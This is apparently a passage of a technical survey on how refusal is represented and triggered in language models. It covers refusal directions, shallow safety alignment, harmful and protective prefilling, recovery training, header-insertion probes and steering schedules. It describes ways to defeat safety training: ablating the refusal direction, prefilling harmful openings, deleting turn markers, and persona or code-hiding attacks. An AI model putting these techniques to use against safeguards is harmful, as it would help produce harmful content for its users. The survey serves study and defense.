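Most of the evidence on refusal comes from reading and steering activations, not from patching them position by position. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues built a steering vector for refusal, the refusal direction r, from harmful and harmless prompts, using activations at the template tokens after the user's message. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. Removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones:

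h′ = h − (r · h) r, with r scaled to length one

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether the refusal direction also represents harmfulness. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token, using prompts where the model's refusal didn't match the prompt's harmfulness. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful requests it answered resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last template token they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Their conference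 slides report that the two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and that deleting the marker that closes the user's message can stop the model from refusing.

That observation fits the conclusion of *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) that many safety-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region. The template tokens are a natural place for this information to gather because they are the first positions that can attend to the entire request. In masked diffusion models, attention runs in both directions, so tokens before the instruction can attend to it too. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) extracted effective refusal directions from those tokens as well.

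The exact position varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) reads the refusal direction at the fifth-from-last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B and at the last one in Qwen3-8B. When Llama was asked hazardous questions that it usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, and the model almost always answered with a letter. Switching off ten attention heads that promote answer letters raised the probability of a refusal token from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that a position that carries refusal in one question format can carry a competing answer in another.

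The refusal direction may not be unique either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several directions, all of which increase refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts as steering gets stronger. The directions separate the two kinds of prompt best at intermediate strengths.

In reasoning models, the decision to refuse can come much later than the template. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five responses from each chain. In all four models, responses from the same chain agreed much more than responses from different chains, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. For prompts where the chain made the most difference, they then resampled from successive sentences. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama, the first sentence often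 settled the outcome, whereas in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it was settled gradually. Removing a refusal direction increased harmful responses less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

Another set of template tokens marks the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from activations and applied it at every position. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at these closing tokens. Switching off the roughly 3% of attention heads that most suppressed refusal reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

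Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they took their examples of refusal from harmful prompts and their examples of compliance from ordinary conversations. The probe may therefore have learned to detect harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found the model can represent without refusing. The ablation is stronger evidence, because it shows that particular heads at the end of the reasoning affect what the model does.

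### Why the highest-scoring position may not be the best place to intervene

Intervening at one position that patching shows to carry the information may not stop a behaviour if the information exists in several copies, because the operator may have to act on all of them at once. Copies help an operator who wants to trigger a refusal, since acting on any one of them may be enough.

Later layers can also compensate for a change. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backup heads replaced about 70% of a disabled head's contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. Ranking heads or positions by the effect of removing them would therefore underestimate those with good backups.

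Some patches work by putting the model into a state it would not normally reach. Replacing an activation with zeros always does this, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a less obvious case, in which the experimenter patches only one direction within an activation. Suppose one direction differs between harmful and harmless prompts but has no influence on later layers, while another influences the output but normally stays constant. Patching along a vector that combines the two picks up the difference between the prompts from the first direction and changes the output through the second, even though the model doesn't normally use that route. Steering along such a vector might still work, but its success would not show where the model normally makes the decision.

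The information can also be present too late to matter. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response during three kinds of successful attack. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt, rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and hiding the request in code suppressed both. Under the first two attacks, both signals were strong again once the model was writing the harmful response, yet it kept writing. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signals came too late to redirect the text. But these activations may only reflect the content of the response and have little influence on what comes next, and measuring them cannot rule this out. How clearly the signal can be read also depends on the token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that it becomes clear partway through a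 response if the software inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn.

Finally, patching differs from steering in that it copies an activation computed for a closely matched prompt, which an operator does not have when a real request arrives. A steering vector is averaged over many prompts, and the operator has to choose its strength. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested how well patching results carry over to steering, though for heads rather than positions. When they induced refusals in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at a strength of 6, steering the top 5% of heads succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 12% for a random 5%. The advantage disappeared when they steered 10% of heads, with success rates of 88% for the top heads and 90% for random ones. Steering every head at a strength of 1 worked 94% of the time, but doubling the strength reduced this to 6%. Choosing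 heads by patching was therefore useful mainly when the team steered very few of them. An operator can likewise use patching to shortlist positions, but then has to steer at each one to find out which works best.

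## Fixing the opening words of a response

Prefilling is the simplest of the three interventions because it changes only the text. It sets the opening words, which in many chat models determine whether the response is a refusal. A few prefilled words can make a model without safety training refuse a harmful request, or make a safety-trained model answer one.

### Why a refusal depends on its first words

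The standard account is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then supplied similar openings to the base versions of both models, which had been trained to continue text but not for safety. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

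| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary writing, people who apologise and decline rarely go on to give instructions. The base models had already learned this pattern, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a few opening phrases more likely.

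To test whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned (safety-trained) and base versions of each model along the same harmful answers. At each position k they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are:

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v) log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models see the same prompt and the same k − 1 tokens of the answer. Suppose the aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 98% and "Sure" 2% at the first position, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is about 1.5. If both models give the same probabilities at position 30, the divergence there is 0. In the real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The researchers called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

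They suggest that the usual training methods never reach the later positions. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. When a model instead learns from rewards on its own responses, it soon refuses from the first word, so it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that the reward could penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on the size of the training signal. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict the next words fairly well, so it learns less from them. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off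 at around 0.5, where the training signal is still half its maximum. The paper's formal result assumes probabilities close to 1, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of it.

Qi and colleagues also limited how much later training could change the first tokens of a response. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless task, summarising conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on changes to the rest, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model summarised almost as well.

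### Teaching a model to recover from a bad opening

If the first tokens mostly determine how a model behaves, a response with a harmful opening should stay harmful. People who can write the opening of a response can exploit this to obtain harmful answers, so researchers test models by supplying harmful openings of different lengths. Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after training it, as a remedy, on what they called safety recovery examples.

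Each recovery example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal that begins mid-sentence. The researchers set k to 0 half the time and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. They used only 256 harmful requests, and mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers so that its other behaviour would not change. The table shows how often the model went on to produce harmful content.

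| Length of the harmful opening | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

In the original model, five tokens of a harmful opening had about three-quarters of the effect of forty, so when such an opening works, most of its effect comes from the first few tokens. Recovery training nearly removed the effect at every length tested and, as intended, increased the divergence from the base model at later positions. It slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a general test of helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

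Recovery training also helped when nobody supplied an opening. Qi and colleagues sampled responses under many settings of temperature, top-k and top-p, which sometimes produces an opening that the model would rarely choose. On the 330 instructions, this produced harmful content 54.9% of the time with the original model and 11.3% after recovery training. The training had made harmful openings unlikely and had also made what the model wrote after them safer.

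Later training methods have pushed the change further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Over positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 for a method that introduces training examples in stages. With natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely. Even the baseline therefore affected tokens beyond the first few.

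### Testing refusals at depths of up to 2,500 tokens

Qi and colleagues tested openings of up to 40 tokens, well within the 100 their training covered. In October 2025, *Any-Depth Alignment* extended the test to 2,500 tokens and included newer models. The researchers obtained long harmful responses, averaging more than 3,500 tokens, from a model they had deliberately misaligned. They gave the first d tokens of each response to the model under test as the start of its own response, then searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

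Newer models had the same weakness. On one standard set of harmful requests, fixing the first 25 tokens of the response lowered refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens and between 0% and 15% with more tokens fixed. These figures may understate recovery somewhat, because searching for set phrases within a 50-token window misses refusals that come later or use other words.

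Recovery training only delayed the failure. At a depth of 500 tokens, recovery-trained models refused about 40% of the time on average. The researchers attribute the decline to a conflict between most training, which rewards a model for continuing its text smoothly, and recovery examples, which teach it a habit of breaking off that doesn't extend far beyond the depths in those examples.

They then tried an intervention that leaves the model's weights alone. The researchers took the header tokens, which are the template tokens that open the model's turn, and inserted them again in the middle of a harmful response, as if a new turn were beginning. Many models then refused. In a running system, this becomes a repeated check:

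1. After every 100 tokens or so, pause the response and make a temporary copy that reuses the key–value cache.
2. Insert the header tokens into the copy and let the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, stop the original response and show the refusal. Otherwise, discard the copy and continue the original.

The header probably has this effect for two reasons. During safety training, the model produced refusals directly after these tokens many thousands of times, so they are strongly associated with refusing. The tokens can also attend to everything written so far, including the harmful text, which did not exist when the model processed the original header. The answer to an attack prompt is usually plainly harmful, even if the prompt disguises the request.

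Other tokens worked less well, which suggests that the interruption alone is not the cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe detected harmfulness much more accurately at any header token than at an inserted line break. In one example with Gemma 2, internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted header. This example is only suggestive, because the tool that extracted those features was trained on the base version of Gemma 2, not the chat version.

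### Reading the header with a linear probe

The second version of the check does not wait for the model to write a refusal. It inserts the header, takes the activation h at one header token in a middle layer, and calculates

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled conversations. The researchers took about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful responses, cut them at 500 tokens, and recorded activations every 25 tokens. On held-out examples, probes at the header were more than 99.5% accurate across model families, consistently better than probes at the last ordinary token. In plots of Llama's activations, harmful and harmless responses overlapped right after the prompt. They separated as the response grew longer, but only at inserted header tokens.

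These are the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of harmful text. The middle column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

| Method | Refused or stopped | False refusals or alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
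| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 4) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Re-inserted header | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe at the header | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last column counts the model's own refusals in the first two rows and false alarms from the check in the other rows. The probe therefore adds very few unnecessary refusals, but it does not reduce Gemma's 14% to 0.4%. On seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge, its false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 1.8%.

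The probe's near-perfect scores at great depth may come partly from recognising one model's style. The harmful responses in its training data and the harmful openings in the test came from a deliberately misaligned GPT model, while the harmless responses came from other collections. A separate test makes style recognition unlikely to be the main explanation. The researchers used four kinds of attack prompt, so that each model wrote its own response, and checked every 25 tokens. With Gemma-2-9B, 76.5% of attacks succeeded against the unchanged model, 62.5% after recovery training, 19.5% with the re-inserted header and 2.0% with the probe.

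A larger weakness is that fine-tuning can erode both defenses. After only 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, a recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still detected more than 99% of harmful openings after 1,000 steps, but one kind of attack prompt evaded it 44% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore test the probe again, and probably retrain it.

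Each probe check takes about as much computation as generating one token. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a check took about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes of memory, however long the response. A separate classifier has to read the whole response, which took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes at 10,000 tokens. Checking with the probe every 100 tokens adds about 1% to the computation, while the version that writes up to 20 tokens at each check can add 20%. Both versions can let some harmful text through before the next check, and the probe needs access to the model's activations. For Claude Sonnet 4, which outsiders can reach only through an interface, the researchers imitated the header by adding an extra model turn after the harmful text. This restored refusals to at least 90% at all depths.

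### Training with the refusal direction randomly removed

Recovery examples prepare a model for bad text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also prepared models for a bad internal state. Many attack prompts weaken the activation along the refusal direction, so the team removed that direction at random during fine-tuning while the model practised refusing. At layer l and position t, the activation becomes

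h′ = h − Q_l M_{l,t} (r · h) r

where r is again the refusal direction, and Q_l and M_{l,t} are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The removal happens only when both are 1. At the team's preferred setting of p = 0.5, this is a quarter of the time. The training data also included recovery examples in which the refusal follows 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

When the team supplied harmful openings to Llama-3-8B, the original model continued with harmful content 86.8% of the time, and the fully trained model did so 0.4% of the time. Almost all of the improvement came from the recovery examples. Random removal without recovery examples left the failure rate at 83.7%, while recovery examples without random removal reduced it to 3.0%. Random removal added resistance to tampering with the activations. The next table shows how often Llama-3-8B produced harmful content when the researchers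 removed its refusal direction at run time, and how often it refused harmless prompts.

| Removal probability p in training | Harmful responses with the direction removed | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The protection appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5, and unnecessary refusals rise quickly after that. The harmless prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Results also varied between models, and Llama-2-7B still produced harmful content 36.9% of the time when the team removed its refusal direction.

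There is little evidence on how far into a response this protection lasts. Xie and colleagues showed that existing models fail more often as the harmful opening gets longer, but for their own trained models they report a single failure rate, not broken down by length. Their training used openings of 20 to 25 tokens, and the effect of recovery training over 1 to 100 tokens had largely worn off by 500, so there is little reason to assume that the protection lasts for hundreds of tokens.

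### Is the knowledge of harm missing or unused?

These results support two readings of shallow alignment. One is that safety exists only in the first tokens, so nothing stops a model that gets past them. The other is that the model still represents the harm later in the response but does not act on it. If the first reading is right, an intervention scheduled late in the response needs an outside source to judge what is harmful, such as a separate classifier. Under the second, the operator can read that information from the model or prompt the model to use it.

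The original evidence doesn't distinguish between them. A low divergence at position 30 shows that the aligned and base models give the next token similar probabilities there, but their activations could still differ. Likewise, a model that continues a harmful opening could have failed to detect the harm, or could have detected it without responding to it.

The probe goes further, because it detects information about harm in activations hundreds of tokens into a response that the model is still continuing. This rules out the strict claim that nothing remains, but it does not show that the information came from safety training. A base model must also represent a text's topic to continue it, and "instructions for a crime" is one such topic. Training the same probe on a base model would help to distinguish what came from safety training from what came from pretraining. If the probe worked equally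 well there, the recognition of harm would have come from pretraining, and safety training would have added the refusal.

Re-inserting the header is a better test of whether the model can use the information, because the weights stay the same and the model itself writes the refusal. But the header also starts a new turn, and the start of a turn is where safety training has the most effect. The result therefore supports part of each reading. The tendency to refuse is concentrated at the start of a turn, and the information that should trigger it remains available long afterwards.

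In some models, re-inserting the header is not enough to trigger a refusal. With Ministral-8B, it failed on 60% of attack prompts, while the probe missed 2%. The probe could therefore detect harm at the header even when the model did not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in prompts.

Recovery training supports the same conclusion. Training on 256 harmful requests seems unlikely to teach a model what harm is, but it might well teach a model that already recognises harm to refuse partway through a response. On balance, the first reading describes these models' behaviour fairly well, and the second describes what they represent internally.

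### Supplying a safe opening

An operator who wants to prevent a harmful answer can supply the start of a refusal. The longest opening reduced harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% in one base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the other. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, every refusal opening that Qi and colleagues tried reduced them from 2.1% to 0%. The wording matters because "I apologize" can be followed by "for the delay", or by a warning and then an answer. Adding "but I cannot" rules out most of these continuations. Supplying the opening also prevents the model from starting a harmful answer through a rare choice of first tokens, since it no longer samples them.

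GPT-4 judged complete responses in these tests, so the results indicate that the effect usually lasts for the rest of the response. But Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage later in the text could make a response harmful even after a long refusal, so a safe start gives little protection if other text can be inserted partway through. The next response in the conversation also needs its own fixed opening.

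A greater difficulty is that a supplied refusal also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The operator therefore needs a gate that recognises harmful ones, and the gate's misses soon account for most of the remaining harmful responses. If a gate catches 90% of harmful requests to the Llama base model, the harmful share is 0.9 × 2.1% + 0.1 × 68.6%, or about 8.7%. Nearly four-fifths of that comes from requests the gate missed, so improving the wording of the opening further would barely help.

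An opening can instead make the model assess the request before committing to a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to begin with an assessment rather than a refusal phrase, followed by a decision token that governs the rest of the response. The divergence between the trained and untrained models spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. The paper concludes that this keeps the advantage of acting early without relying on a fragile phrase. However, the peak suggests that the response still depends heavily on one position, even though more text now precedes it.

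A reasoning model generates a chain of thought before its answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found that this chain of thought often determines whether the model refuses, so a safe opening placed after it may have to counteract hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The operator could instead supply the start of the reasoning, or intervene mid-response by inserting corrective phrases into it.

A similar question about what counts as early arises for diffusion language models, which fill in the whole response over a series of denoising steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) finds that their refusals appear within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. The result for positions is less informative than the result for steps, because the study identifies refusals by their opening phrases, which come at the beginning of a response.

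### Whether callers may still write the opening

Whether developers can prefill a response now depends on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the newest Claude models still reject prefilled responses, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. The restriction applies only to the last turn, so developers can still include model messages earlier in a conversation. To continue an interrupted response, Anthropic recommends quoting the partial text in a new user message and asking the model to continue. This moves the text from the model's turn to the user's, so measurements of how well prefilling works may not carry over.

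DeepSeek still offers the feature, which is described in its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*. The caller marks the last message as the model's own and sets a parameter that makes the response begin with it. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents another beta field that lets the caller supply reasoning text along with the opening. Huawei Cloud supports prefix completion on models it hosts, according to documentation updated in August 2026.

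Protective prefilling is therefore an option for operators who run open-weight models or use a service that permits it. The interface for recent Claude models does not let developers or their users supply the opening of a response, whether safe or harmful. The extra model turn that restored refusals in Claude Sonnet 4 would also fail on these models, because it leaves a model message at the end of the request.

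## Choosing where steering starts and how long it lasts

Prefilling sets the opening of a response, but steering can act at any position, so the operator has to choose where to start adding the vector and when to stop. The operator can steer all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, one decoding step, a window of several steps, every response token, or every token in both prompt and response. The right choice depends mainly on which word determines the outcome and whether the text after that word preserves that outcome.

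### Steering the prompt

Steering all prompt tokens means adding αv at every position while the model processes the prompt, then stopping. The model generates the response without further steering, but it attends to altered keys and values at every prompt position. This suits behaviour that depends on how the model interprets a request, such as whether the 35-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier asks the user or acts alone.

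The drawback is that the push disturbs the request too, because every name, number and instruction in the prompt shifts in the same direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what happens in the extreme. With a push at every position, the scores for the next token are

scores = normalise(h + αv + R(α)) × W

where W converts the final activation into token scores and R(α) collects the indirect effects of the push on later layers. R(α) stays bounded because each layer normalises its input. As α grows, αv therefore swamps everything else, and the scores no longer depend on the prompt at all.

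Steering the prompt can also require extra storage. Services often store the keys and values of a shared system prompt and reuse them across requests, and a steered prompt needs its own copy.

Steering only the last prompt token leaves the rest of the prompt intact. It can change the first response token directly, and it alters one entry in the cache. It suits outcomes that depend on the opening words, such as refusals in many chat models. If the first word doesn't decide the outcome, any effect has to come through that single cache entry.

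### One push at the first response token

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of a single steering intervention. They told six models to answer questions directly, without explanation, and used steering to make them reason anyway.

To find what to steer, they ran 1,000 arithmetic word problems from a collection called GSM8K, once with the direct instruction and once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. They compared sparse-autoencoder features at the first generation step, took those that differed most between the two prompts, and kept the ones that helped when steered individually. They then raised the chosen features and added only the resulting change to the model's activation:

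h′ = h + decode(raised features) − decode(original features)

Subtracting the second term keeps the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error out of the model. The researchers steered only the computation that produces the first response token. According to their equations, this computation happens at the last prompt token, so "the first decoding step" in this experiment refers to that position.

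The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test problems, with the average response length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered once | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
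| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

Steering required only one feature in both Llama models, five in the Qwen models and ten in the Gemma models. In most models, steering once recovered most of the benefit of a step-by-step prompt, and the Llama responses were much shorter.

The change in the first token suggests how steering once can affect a whole response. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely first tokens without steering included "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the most likely was "Let". A response that opens with "Let" usually goes on to work through the problem instead of answering almost immediately. The effect could therefore persist through the generated text alone. Prefilling "Let" in the unsteered model would show whether steering has any effect beyond producing that word.

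The choice of vector mattered as much as the timing. He and colleagues also steered at the same step with an ordinary vector, the average difference between activations under the two prompts. Llama-3.1-8B reached 68.4%, but Gemma-3-4B reached only 16.2% and Qwen3-4B hardly changed. If steering at a single step fails, the operator should try another vector before concluding that the behaviour needs longer steering.

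On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the push helped little or not at all. Accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 32.8% to 27.7% in Qwen3-4B, and from 41.9% to 44.9% in Llama-3.3-70B. The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy in all six models, so the researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps little on these questions.

Response length may be part of the reason. In Llama-3.3-70B and both Qwen models, step-by-step responses to GPQA averaged 495–510 tokens with little variation, which suggests that many reached a length limit before giving an answer. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model wrote over 3,700 tokens on average after the intervention, and its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% it reached with a step-by-step prompt. An intervention can therefore take hold, getting the model to start reasoning, without improving its answers.

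### Why later pushes did less

He et al. then applied the single-step steering at later decoding steps in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered one feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared. When they steered ten features together, the benefit declined gradually, and the responses were longer. They conclude that one feature can trigger reasoning at the start, but that sustaining the reasoning and writing it out depend on several features.

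The researchers acknowledge a problem with this comparison: some direct answers end after about three tokens, before a push planned for step five can happen. If 70% of responses finished before step five, even a push that always worked could change only the other 30%, and some of those would already contain the answer. The decline therefore partly reflects how quickly the model answers. A fairer test would count only responses that are still running and have not yet given an answer when the push is due, or use a task where the model normally writes for longer before deciding.

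Steering ten features probably changes the activation more than steering one, which might also explain the slower decline with ten. Matching the size of the change in the two conditions would test this explanation.

In a further experiment, the researchers suppressed 25 of the features in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses stayed about the same length. This shows that the features matter, but because the researchers suppressed them throughout the prompt and the response, it doesn't show whether they matter only at the start or throughout.

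### A window just before the deciding word

In some tasks, steering at the earliest point is too early. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs. (Tense places an event in the past, present or future, and aspect marks it as, for example, completed or ongoing.) In one task, the model was given examples of sentences repeated exactly and then had to repeat a sentence itself. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B toward the past tense while it repeated "It is snowing."

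| Where they steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. |
| Response token before the verb ("It") | It was snowing. |
| First verb token in the response ("is") | It is snowing. |
| Final tokens throughout generation | It was a day… |

At the last prompt token, the model predicts "It", which is the same in both tenses. Steering there couldn't change the tense of that word, and its effect through the cache was too weak to change the verb one token later. Steering at "It" worked because the next token was the verb. Steering at "is" was too late because the verb was already in the text. Steering throughout generation changed the tense but also the rest of the sentence.

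This comparison covers only two tenses and three examples per task, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often each option works. In a second task, where the model had to change a sentence's tense or aspect, steering worked during generation but not on the prompt.

An operator rarely knows exactly which token will decide an outcome. Steering over a window of several decoding steps allows for this uncertainty, but it also steers some tokens that did not need it. A window suits outcomes that are decided at a roughly predictable place in the response, such as the first sentence or the end of the reasoning. The outcome curve can show where to put the window, and a gate can select individual tokens to steer.

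### Steering every response token

Steering every response token can affect every word after the first. To affect the first word too, the operator has to steer the last prompt token as well. Steering the whole response suits features that could change at any point, but it also alters many tokens that already fit the intended behavior.

Klerings and colleagues measured how well such steering works on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered the latest position at each generation step, then ran the output through the unmodified model and used a probe to check the tense or aspect. An output counted as degenerate if it had no verb or was too repetitive. Their main measure, efficacy, is the share of all outputs that had the intended feature and were not degenerate.

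When the model could write any sentence, efficacy for tense was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen, so at most 6% and 4% of outputs were degenerate. For aspect, efficacy was 66% and 51%, so up to 34% and 49% of outputs could have been degenerate. When the prompt contained examples to follow, efficacy ranged from 18% to 73%. The researchers chose the layer and strength with the highest efficacy for each task, so the figures will probably be somewhat lower on new prompts.

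Steering can also change what the model writes about, which efficacy doesn't measure. When asked for a random sentence, the unsteered Llama wrote about the sun shining. When steered toward the present tense, it began "I am a 25-year-old man". Steering changed the content less when the prompt constrained the response more. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between steered and unsteered outputs was 0.56 when the model could write any sentence, 0.69 when it had to repeat one, and 0.77 when it had to change the tense or aspect.

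The steering strength, α, also has to fit the model. Llama needed values between 5 and 25, while Qwen needed 100–250. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm of Qwen's activations, which means that adding the same vector changes them proportionally less.

Steering every token in both the prompt and the response combines the effects and the damage of steering each one alone. It can be used to test whether a vector works at all, and it suits features that depend on both how the model reads the request and how it writes the response. If the vector works, the operator can then run a start–stop sweep to find out how much of the steering is unnecessary.

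### Reducing the strength as the response grows

If the steered text itself encourages the behaviour, the model may need less steering later on. Scalena and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Mistral 7B. They steered toward a chosen language, toward safe or unsafe content, and toward formal or informal style, using a separate vector for each generation step. They compared one push at the first step, a constant strength, and a strength that falls in a straight line to zero:

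αᵢ = α × (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

Here i is the generation step and M is the total number of steps.

Steering only once rarely worked. When steered toward Italian, the model began its answer with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Steering had changed the first token as intended, but that token also fitted an English sentence. Steering once did produce safe and formal responses, but the model usually wrote those without steering, so they are little evidence of how well steering once works.

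Constant steering usually produced the intended feature, but made the text less fluent at high strengths. Reducing the strength during generation kept most of the effect with less loss of fluency. However, a straight-line decline also halves the total amount of steering, so the improvement may come from steering less overall rather than from steering early. A comparison with constant steering at half the strength would separate the two explanations.

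The researchers then proposed Dynamic Activation Composition, which sets the strength at each token by checking how much difference steering would make. The software computes the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with steering at strength 2, p_steered. It keeps only the most likely tokens from each and sets

αᵢ = min(KL(p, p_steered), 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If steering would barely change the probabilities, α is close to zero. The check requires extra computation at every token.

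When the researchers steered language together with unsafe content or informal style, this method usually gave the best balance between the intended features and fluency. The steering strength typically fell sharply after the first few tokens. For language, it fell once the response contained a few complete words in the target language. A low strength means that the unmodified model would now make nearly the same choices, which is direct evidence that the text generated so far, rather than the steering, was maintaining the intended features.

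A straight-line decline also requires the operator to know or guess how long the response will be. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a formula for multi-step reasoning that avoids this:

αₜ = α × (1/(1 + ωt))ᵏ

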